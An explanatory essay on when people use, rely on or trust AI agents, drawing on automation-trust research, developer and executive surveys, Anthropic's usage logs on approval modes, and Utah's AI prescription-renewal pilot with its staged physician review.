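# Trusting AI on its record: verified performance, and the difference between using a system and relying on it

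## What it means to use, rely on and trust an AI system

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is about when people should depend on AI systems, and on what grounds. It grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, in which engineers and psychologists found operators depending on failing machines and ignoring working ones. The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Many people who build and run technology use agents every day and say that they do not trust them. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "use", "rely on" and "trust" mean, and people use the three terms interchangeably in everyday speech.

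### One agent, three arrangements

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its online shop's software. The agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands. Once its changes go live, customers' orders pass through the new code.

The company could have a programmer approve each command before the agent runs it. Anthropic calls this setting Manual mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a terminal session starts in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode, and the user can switch to looser modes with a keystroke. In the loosest mode, the agent can act without the user's approval, except for a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically.

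Alternatively, the agent could work alone for an hour, and the programmer could read the finished change before releasing it. Or the agent could finish at night and the change could go live once the automatic tests pass, without anyone reading it. OpenAI lists settings across the same range for its coding agent, Codex. It can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files and networks it can reach), or never to ask.

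The company uses the agent in all three arrangements. Use, or deployment, means putting a system to work, whether or not anyone checks what it does. Oversight means that a person checks the system's output or actions, before, during or after the act, and has the power to stop or correct it. Reliance means acting on a system's output or letting its action stand. A programmer who reads a change and then releases it still relies on the agent for whatever her reading did not cover. Unsupervised reliance is reliance with no human check before the consequences arrive, as when the company releases code at night that no one has read.

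One job can have several consequences, and a review may come before some of them but after others. The programmer reads the finished change before any customer uses it, but after the agent has run its commands. If one of those commands deleted a database, her review comes too late to prevent it. The company is therefore overseeing the code but relying on the agent to run commands unsupervised.

Limiting what an agent can do is different from overseeing it, although companies often combine the two. OpenAI separates what Codex can technically do from when it must ask a person first. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody is watching. *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's account of its own practice, describes a configuration that denies the agent open-ended internet access and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. The same configuration sends eligible approval requests to a second AI agent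 instead of a person. The second agent may well catch mistakes, but no person has checked its decisions, so the company is now relying on that agent as well as Codex.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In research on automation, the most cited definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with machines that select data, make decisions or control processes. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability", and they treat reliance as a behaviour.

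Lee and See took the distinction between trust and reliance from a framework in psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Something can interfere at each step. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so an overworked operator may rely on a machine she doesn't trust much. Lee and See therefore warn against inferring trust from behaviour.

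*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) had earlier defined trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The risk begins only when a person acts on this willingness, for example when a supervisor hands an important account to a junior colleague.

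Trust differs from prediction because it involves making oneself vulnerable. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. Vulnerability also explains how people can work with those they distrust. Mayer and colleagues give several reasons for such cooperation, including a lack of alternatives and controls that would punish a betrayal. They treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk that trust involves. By that standard, the programmer who approves every command exposes herself very little to the agent, so there is no contradiction in her using it all day and distrusting it.

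Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that Lee and See describe an attitude, that Mayer and colleagues describe an intention, and that people move from the attitude to the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. The two definitions are close enough to combine into one, in which trust is the attitude of expecting a system to do what is needed and accepting exposure to harm if it does not. However, Mayer and colleagues had in mind parties who seem to act of their own will, and some philosophers doubt that a machine can be such a party.

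### Too much trust and too little

Trustworthiness is a system's fitness to be relied on, regardless of what anyone believes about it. An advertisement can raise trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Their example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew could have corrected the course but did not intervene. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

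As an example of too little trust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. These failures are harder to see because a missed benefit doesn't cause an accident that someone would investigate.

Calibration also requires judging each task separately. A coding agent may be good at small repairs and poor at redesigning a database, so any single level of trust is wrong for at least one of the jobs. Lee and See want trust to be specific to particular functions and moments. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people when they argue that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" should add "trust them to do what?"

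Asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both have to be counted case by case. Suppose an agent is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a programmer approves everything. Her decisions are also right 95 times, which looks good, but she has caught none of the five errors.

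Experience with a system does not reliably fix this. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI predictions each about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. Their ratings did not match the system's actual performance on those cases any more closely as they worked through the 15. The researchers tried several introductions to the system, but only a warning about its limitations reliably affected calibration, and only for the case-by-case ratings. Participants also had trouble telling trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart. They saw only 15 cases and never learned the correct diagnoses, which probably explains part of the result. But many users of AI are in the same position, because they see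 many outputs and seldom find out which were wrong.

### What counts as verified performance

Verified performance is a record of how often a system succeeded and failed on stated tasks, checked by someone able to tell success from failure. To judge the record, a reader needs to know which tasks it covers, what counted as failure, who checked the results, and under what conditions.

The developers trained the system only to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are ordinary moles. On test images kept out of training, it scored about 0.95 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. This means that if one picks a melanoma and a mole at random, the system gives the melanoma the higher risk score about 95 times in 100. This result is no evidence of how well the system detects other skin cancers, because the training and test images contained none.

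The figure also doesn't measure how many melanomas the system would miss in use. That depends on the risk score at which a doctor or an app raises the alarm, and on whether a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm. Overall accuracy can be badly misleading on this point. If 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a program that calls every lesion harmless is 98% accurate but misses every cancer.

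Ventura and colleagues could score the predictions themselves because they had the true diagnoses. With coding agents, it is often less clear who did the checking. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests of people's skill with AI, gives the example of a supervisor who makes a poor decision by treating an agent's report that it has finished as proof that the required checks ran. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the company has only that report as evidence until a person or a separate process runs the tests. Passing tests are also weak evidence if they leave out the part of the shop that handles payments.

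Conditions matter because a system can do well on one kind of input and badly on another that looks much the same to a person. Ventura and colleagues warned some participants that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness may greatly change the system's prediction, even though the lesion is the same.

For the coding agent, one condition is that the programmer is present. Suppose she has reviewed its commands for six months and refused the bad ones, and nothing has gone wrong. That record reflects the agent and the programmer together, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone unless someone also counted the commands she refused. Mayer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with employees. Under strong controls, a manager may attribute good behaviour to the controls and learn little about the employee.

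Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often go beyond a system's record and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the coding agent could include its record, the limits on what it can access, and the ways to undo its changes.

### Trust and reliance come apart in both directions

Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, either can occur without the other.

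| | Relies on the system | Does not rely on the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | A company expects its coding agent's small repairs to be sound and releases them unread. | A driver says that she trusts her navigation system at rush hour, then keeps to her usual road (an example from Wisniewski and colleagues). |
| **Does not trust it** | A programmer doubts the agent's repair but releases it, because the shop is down and nobody else can fix it. | Operators who doubt an automated controller run the paper mill by hand. |

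The driver may be thinking clearly. Wisniewski and colleagues compare what is likely to happen with the system against what is likely without it. A detour that might save or lose ten minutes is not worth taking if her usual road will get her to work slightly early, but it may be worth taking if an accident has blocked every lane. Whether to rely on a system therefore also depends on the alternative, and a record of the system alone covers half of the comparison.

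Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as the programmer with the broken shop does. Her position differs from that of a colleague who distrusts the agent and checks everything it does. Both would say in a survey that they use AI and do not trust it, but only the programmer is exposed if the agent is wrong.

### What would entitle someone to stop checking?

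An agent saves a programmer less time if she must approve every command, and a company with hundreds of agents cannot watch them all. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. But people can trust a system more or less than its performance warrants, so a manager needs better grounds for leaving an agent unsupervised than having come to feel comfortable with it.

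Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Disagreement about AI is largely about how much trust performance can justify without the other two, and what to do before there is much performance to judge. On the second question, Mayer and colleagues suggest that an employee may have to make himself vulnerable to a manager before he can learn how the manager treats vulnerable people, so some of the evidence for trust comes only after he has taken the risk.

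Views differ on when a decision-maker is justified in no longer checking an AI system. One view is that people should trust a system only after its performance is verified, and extend that trust through staged permission, removing oversight step by step as the system meets thresholds fixed in advance. Another is that waiting has drawbacks too, and that people should put AI to work within limits before it has proved itself, because much of the evidence can come only from use. A third is that even a long and clean record is not enough, because it doesn't establish why the system behaved well or who will answer for it when it behaves badly.

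## What surveys and usage records show about use without trust

Many people started using AI at work long before anyone could determine when it was justified to stop checking its work. Researchers and companies have since surveyed these users about how much they trust AI and how much they let it do. AI companies also keep logs, which show some of what users do in practice.

### What developers mean by trusting AI

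Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a survey every year. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, draws on 30,903 responses from 169 countries. About 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, and 62% had a favourable view of using it in their work. Of the respondents, 14,304 also answered a question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents.

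| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

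Four in five developers therefore trust AI only on some condition, most commonly that they can easily check the result. Mayer and colleagues would hardly call this trust, because it depends on being able to monitor the other party. But developers who can check the result may not do so. The 48% may include some who read every line and others who read very little because they know they could.

The tasks developers give to AI fit this answer. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who work with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find and fix bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. A developer can spot mistakes quickly in familiar code and usually has time to fix them before they affect anyone.

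### Did trust rise from 31% to 87% in a year?

Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it", so it counts developers who trust AI only with low-risk work together with those who trust it with important decisions. Stack Overflow could also have reported from the same answers that 23% trust AI for many tasks, or that 7% trust it for important decisions.

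The 31% figure is harder to trace. The 2025 survey asked whether developers trusted the accuracy of AI output. Tech.co's *Survey*, an article on the results, puts the share who did at 33%, down from 43% in 2024. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, puts it at about 30%. Someone may have mistakenly copied the share who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, which was also 31%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). That share had risen to 46% by 2025.

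Even with the right number, the two years are not comparable. In 2025, 33% of developers trusted AI's accuracy, 46% distrusted it, and about a fifth did neither. The 2026 question had no neutral answer and let people say they trusted AI under a condition. If no developer had changed her mind between the surveys, and everyone who had trusted AI or been neutral chose one of the "I trust it" answers in 2026, they would make up 54%. To reach 87%, about 33 percentage points would have to come from the 46% who had distrusted it. This is quite possible, because a developer who doubts AI's accuracy and therefore checks its output can truthfully answer that she trusts it when she can easily verify it.

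The mix of respondents may also have changed. Our World in Data points out that respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

A broader measure rose much less. Tech.co reports that the share of developers with a favourable view of AI went from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. If trust had nearly tripled, one would expect a larger change. Trust may well have risen, but the two surveys cannot show by how much.

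The change between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence, because Stack Overflow reported trust in the accuracy of AI's output for both years. That trust fell by ten points, yet the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* (2025).

People who use AI more often seem to trust it somewhat more. In a smaller survey, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, against 38% of daily users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more often, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

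### What executives say their companies allow

Three surveys from late 2026 asked business leaders how much AI does in their organisations without a person involved. The accounting and consulting firm EY reported one in a press release, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). The Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026) published another. Avanade, a consulting and technology services company, commissioned the third, which Help Net Security reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

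| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, all at organisations that use agents | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| TCS | 1,333 senior leaders at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas | 10% |
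| Avanade, in Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without human approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, since sampling error in random samples of this size would be two or three percentage points at most. The wording of the questions accounts for much more of the differences.

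The press release gives the TCS figure in two versions. In the headline, just 10% of enterprises let AI "act without human oversight". The text is narrower and counts only enterprises that allow this across multiple functions or business areas. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without approval, and uses agents nowhere else, fits the headline but might not fit the text. The other 90% may therefore include companies that don't approve everything their agents do.

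EY's wording is looser in a different way, because an agent can make a decision that a manager reviews before it takes effect, or approve a payment that someone can still reverse. The 41% therefore shows how much authority organisations have given agents, but not how often agents act without oversight. Fewer organisations gave agents specific powers, with 21% letting them initiate financial transactions and 19% letting them sign and execute contracts.

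Avanade's figure is the highest partly because it combines two levels of independence. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives part of the breakdown for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Across all the countries in the survey, 19% of respondents said it completed defined processes from end to end without routine human approval, and 29% said it needed explicit approval before it acted. If the 19% is part of the 54% that Help Net Security reports for generative tools, about 35% of respondents described a more limited arrangement, in which AI acts within set rules without routine review. Avanade also asked about robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office tasks such as copying data between forms. Companies adopt it so that nobody has to approve each step, so a high figure there is weak evidence of trust in agents.

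Figures from the same survey can give very different impressions of how much companies leave to AI. In November 2026, the business services company Genpact published a survey of more than 2,000 executives. According to StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă*, AI led or fully handled 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share a year earlier, but people still made or checked the decision in at least 87% of cases. Both figures can be true if AI does most of the work on a decision and a person signs it off.

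Survey results about access are also easy to misread. CIO Dive reports that two-thirds of leaders surveyed by the IT company Kyndryl had given AI autonomous read and write access to their core systems. An agent with this access could change customers' records, but the figure does not show how often that happens or who looks at the changes.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. EY asked only organisations that already used agents, which raises the share that delegate decisions to them. Avanade asked managers about their own teams, and managers don't always know what their staff do. Among these managers, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, and 31% reported that staff used unapproved tools. Executives may also describe their companies as more advanced than they are. In Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*,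 a Brazilian report on the same survey, about 80% of the Brazilian respondents said their company publicly presents itself as more mature in AI than it is.

All of these companies sell services to businesses that adopt AI. It is hard to say whether this biases their figures up or down, because a consultancy can use a high figure to persuade clients that they are falling behind or a low one to persuade them that they need help. But the sponsors choose the questions and the headlines, and they reach similar conclusions: businesses want more from AI, lack the controls for it, and would benefit from better ones. EY reports that organisations able to monitor their agents, detect errors and recover from them were more likely to name savings of time or cost among their agents' most valuable results. It adds that this is a correlation in self-reported answers.

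EY found that 99% of organisations reported an issue or near miss with an agent in the past year that required someone to step in or repair something. This includes wrong actions that were blocked before they had any effect. EY did not measure how serious the problems were, so an organisation that caught one harmless mistake counts the same as one that lost a database. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year.

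The surveys show more firmly that companies give AI authority while doubting it. In EY's survey, 55% of leaders named the reliability or judgment of agents among their top three barriers to deployment. In Avanade's, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The Avanade answer reflects distrust of the company's own controls, which is different from distrust of the AI, because a manager may think an agent works well and still worry that nobody knows what it has permission to do.

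### What usage logs show

Logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API data it could see only single tool calls, which are individual actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message.

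People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking first. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and that they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck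 or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more input.

The rise in auto-approval also has more than one possible cause. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have changed a setting they never liked. Some of the difference between beginners and veterans may also come from who kept using the agent heavily, rather than from individuals changing their behavior. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it or used it less.

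On the public API, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both numbers are reassuring but rough. Anthropic's model Claude classified the data, most of which staff could not read for privacy reasons. When staff checked Claude's work, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

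In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls alone, 0.8% is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in one job.

The results come from one company's customers over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Code is unusually easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that people in law, medicine or finance may be slower to change how they supervise agents, because checking the output can take as much expertise as producing it.

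Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures, though it is a product announcement rather than a new edition of the study. Users approved 97% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses these requests, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent run almost anything on a computer. The quarter cannot be compared with the 20% and 40% from February to find a trend, because Anthropic did not count the same thing.

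The announcement also changed what later figures will mean. From 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans start in auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A session without manual approval may now mean only that the user kept the default, whereas before the change it usually meant that someone had chosen to give up manual approval.

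None of these figures measures whether people rely on the finished work without checking it, because a developer who lets the agent run every command may still read all of its code before releasing it.

### Altman's two hours

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the same change in himself. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that he told developers in January 2026 he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but gave in after about two hours.

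He has given two different reasons. He told the developers that the agent "seems to really do reasonable things". In a conversation transcribed in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, he said that his rule against letting Codex run unchecked lasted about two hours "because it was so useful". Reasonable behavior is evidence that the agent can be trusted, although two hours of it is very little. Usefulness is a reason to want the agent to run freely, but it would be just as strong a reason if the agent were dangerous.

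Altman seems to know this. He told the developers that the failures might be catastrophic but were so rare that people would slide into hoping for the best. If failures are rare, almost everyone who stops being careful will have a good experience at first, which will encourage them to stay careless. His story shows that someone can understand this risk well, make a rule against it and still break the rule the same day, though one executive's account of using his own product is weak evidence of what others do.

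### Why people use what they do not trust

The simplest explanation is that checking the work takes less time than doing it. Suppose a repair takes a programmer an hour by hand, and she can check an agent's attempt in 10 minutes. If the agent fails one time in three and she then does the repair herself, she spends 10 minutes on every repair plus 60 minutes on a third of them, which averages 30 minutes. This is half the time she would take alone, even though she would be right to distrust the agent. If the check took 45 minutes, the average would be 65 minutes, and she would be faster alone. The calculation ignores the time she spends instructing the agent and assumes she catches every failure.

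If this explanation is right, people should use AI mostly where they can easily check it, and they largely do. Developers use it much more for familiar code than for live systems, and people use agents more for software than for anything else. In Stack Overflow's smaller survey, only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation, which they could check its answers against.

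However, the ease of checking explains less about how people use AI on hard tasks. On Anthropic's API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and they may come from more experienced users. Either way, people still hand over work when it becomes harder to check, and they check less of it. Some executives say they would go further. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a survey of 800 executives for the software company Dataiku, in which 72% said they would approve critical decisions by agents even if they could not review the reasoning.

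Another explanation, for which there is some evidence, is that competition and employers push people to use AI before they trust it. In Avanade's survey, 87% of managers said that AI projects needed faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive. Most of that group also said that the approval process needed to work better, so they want to speed up a process in which they have little confidence. A survey by Culture Amp, which makes employee feedback software, found that some workers wanted to know what their employers hoped to achieve with AI. *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit* (Kobie, 2026) describes workers who are told to use AI but not told why.

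But the same workers were eager to have the tools, as are most developers. Pressure from above also cannot explain why people use AI against their employer's wishes. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted in Avanade's survey to uploading company information to an AI app, and claimed to understand the security implications. In the same survey, 45% of respondents listed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while only 26% listed deploying AI as quickly as possible. People can name a priority without acting on it, so this does not rule out pressure. But pressure is probably a better explanation for why some reluctant people use AI at all than for why willing users stop checking its work.

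Habit and convenience explain better than trust does why users stop checking. Permission requests interrupt the user's work and nearly always concern something harmless. After a few hundred, she may approve them without reading or turn them off. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented on Anthropic's August figures that "confirmation fatigue is real". Anthropic also took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, although it was promoting a new product that replaces the clicking.

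The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most of the requests probably deserved approval. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of its individual requests for permission. Some of that gap must arise because plans involve choices on which people can reasonably differ. But it does show that users will reject an agent's proposal when they care to judge it.

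Users might also stop checking because they have learned from experience that the agent is reliable, which would be a better reason than fatigue. One way to tell the two apart is by how selective users are. Someone who had learned what an agent does well would let it do those tasks unchecked and keep checking the rest. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were very broad. A common kind permits any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. Rules like these look more like an attempt to stop the interruptions than a judgment about particular tasks.

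However, experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that many of them keep watching after they stop approving each action. Some users probably keep watching while others don't, and the same person may be attentive in the morning and careless by evening. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" has started to rely on the agent in a new way, but her opinion of it may not have changed. She might still tell a Stack Overflow survey the next day that she trusts AI when she can easily verify the output.

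## The case for withholding trust until there is a record

Some people who use AI without trusting it defend this as a policy of using AI systems now, checking the results, and stopping the checks only when a record of performance justifies it. By that standard, a user who clicks "don't ask again" because she is tired of being asked has stopped checking too early, even if nothing goes wrong.

### Leaders who say trust must be earned

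Ken DiCross, who founded the blockchain company Wire Network, says in Gizmodo's *Crypto Founder Ken DiCross on How He Uses AI* that he uses AI for everything but doesn't trust it. When AI drafts a contract for him, he still sends it to his lawyers. He leaves his presentations entirely to AI, presumably because a bad slide does less harm than a bad contract.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, similarly warned people in a BBC interview not to "blindly trust" what AI tells them and urged them to use it alongside other sources, according to SAYS's *AI Tools Are Prone To Errors*. Google was adding its Gemini 3.0 model to its search engine at the time, so he was asking users to do checking that the product did not require.

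Prashanth Chandrasekar of Stack Overflow says that developers' trust "is earned through transparency, source attribution, and rich technical context". In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, he calls their scepticism a "critical safeguard" as agents become more autonomous. His conditions are only partly about a record of performance. A developer can use a link to a source to check one answer, but not to learn how often the answers are right. Chandrasekar also has a commercial interest, because Stack Overflow sells companies a product for managing verified internal knowledge.

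Marco Argenti, the technology chief of the bank Goldman Sachs, took an early version of this position in June 2024. He told the reporter Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Goldman Sachs CIO says AI tools may offer superhuman productivity*, that the bank was slow to approve AI tools because "there is so much that we don't know yet about these models", and that "my job is not to be too impatient". That same week, the bank announced that it would give GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to more than 9,000 developers, about 80% of its engineers. Copilot's code had to pass the same quality checks as all the bank's other code, so Argenti was allowing wide use of the tool without yet relying on it.

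None of the four gave a figure for how good a record would have to be.

### Why wait for a record?

Leaders have a personal reason to wait. The person who approves an agent will get little thanks if it saves thousands of employees a few minutes each, but will have to explain why nobody was checking if it sends clients' money to the wrong accounts. Argenti linked his own patience to working at a highly regulated bank. Personal risk explains leaders' hesitation better than it justifies it, because a leader protecting her own position may turn down a system that would help her customers on balance.

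Impressions are also poor evidence, because a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. DiCross caught an AI system failing a maths problem that he thought a six-year-old could do, but he could catch it only because he knew the answer. He warns that people who don't understand the code AI writes for them cannot tell whether it is secure. Such a user could be satisfied for months because she had not noticed the errors.

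Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Chandrasekar told McKinsey that senior developers are sceptical partly because AI tools are "probabilistic rather than deterministic", and they are used to writing code that behaves predictably. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. An agent that fails one time in ten will still pass three trials in a row 73% of the time.

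Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and courts look to earlier cases, but both have few to draw on for AI agents. Even so, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a company called Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI system to the same standard as a doctor. The policy shows that one insurer accepted the risk of one narrow use, but it does not replace years of claims.

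Many of the performance figures come from sellers, so regulators have good reason to want their own. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases, and one of its founders, Adam Oskowitz, has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Both founders co-wrote the study behind the 99.2% figure. Its cases were urgent-care consultations, whereas the company was asking for permission to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions.

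### How staged permission works

Waiting for a record is only useful if someone produces one. Staged permission does this while the system is already at work. A company could apply it to a coding agent as follows:

1. **Define the task and what counts as failure.** The company can keep score on "small repairs to product pages", but "coding" is too broad. It also ranks the failures, because a misplaced button matters less than a wrong price.
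2. **Review everything.** A programmer reads each repair before it goes live, and accepts or rejects it.
3. **Count.** The company records each repair she rejects, and also each job the agent passed to a person without needing to.
4. **Compare the count with a threshold fixed beforehand.** Otherwise, whoever wants to release the agent can look at the result first and then decide that it is good enough.
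5. **Move to sampling.** Programmers check all repairs after they go live, and later only a random share of them.
6. **Keep a rule for restoring review.** A serious failure or a new version of the model sends the agent back to full review.

The fifth step changes what checking can achieve. A programmer who reads every repair in advance can stop each bad one. If she reads a random tenth of them afterwards, she will miss about nine in ten of the bad repairs, and the ones she finds will already have reached customers. Sampling can warn the company that failures are becoming more common, but it protects few individual customers. The company should move to sampling only if it can tolerate the failures it will miss.

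The idea is older than AI agents. Aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from airports as engine failures became rarer.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Utah does not normally allow this without a licensed prescriber, so the state agreed to suspend enforcement of some of its rules for 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft.

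A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks her about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The permitted list has about 190 drugs, from vitamin C to blood thinners.

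Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract only requires doctors to review decisions in advance for the first 250 patients across all medications, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the number as 250 patients. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Under the contract's rule, the system could finish the first phase after renewing blood thinners for few people or none.

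In the second phase, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone out. In the third, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. One measure, the share of requests the system approves, doesn't show whether the system is safe, because a system that approved everything would score 100%. The state can stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but that power doesn't specify when full review should resume.

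TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

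Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favorable figure, with at least one doctor finding the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, they might have objected to some of them.

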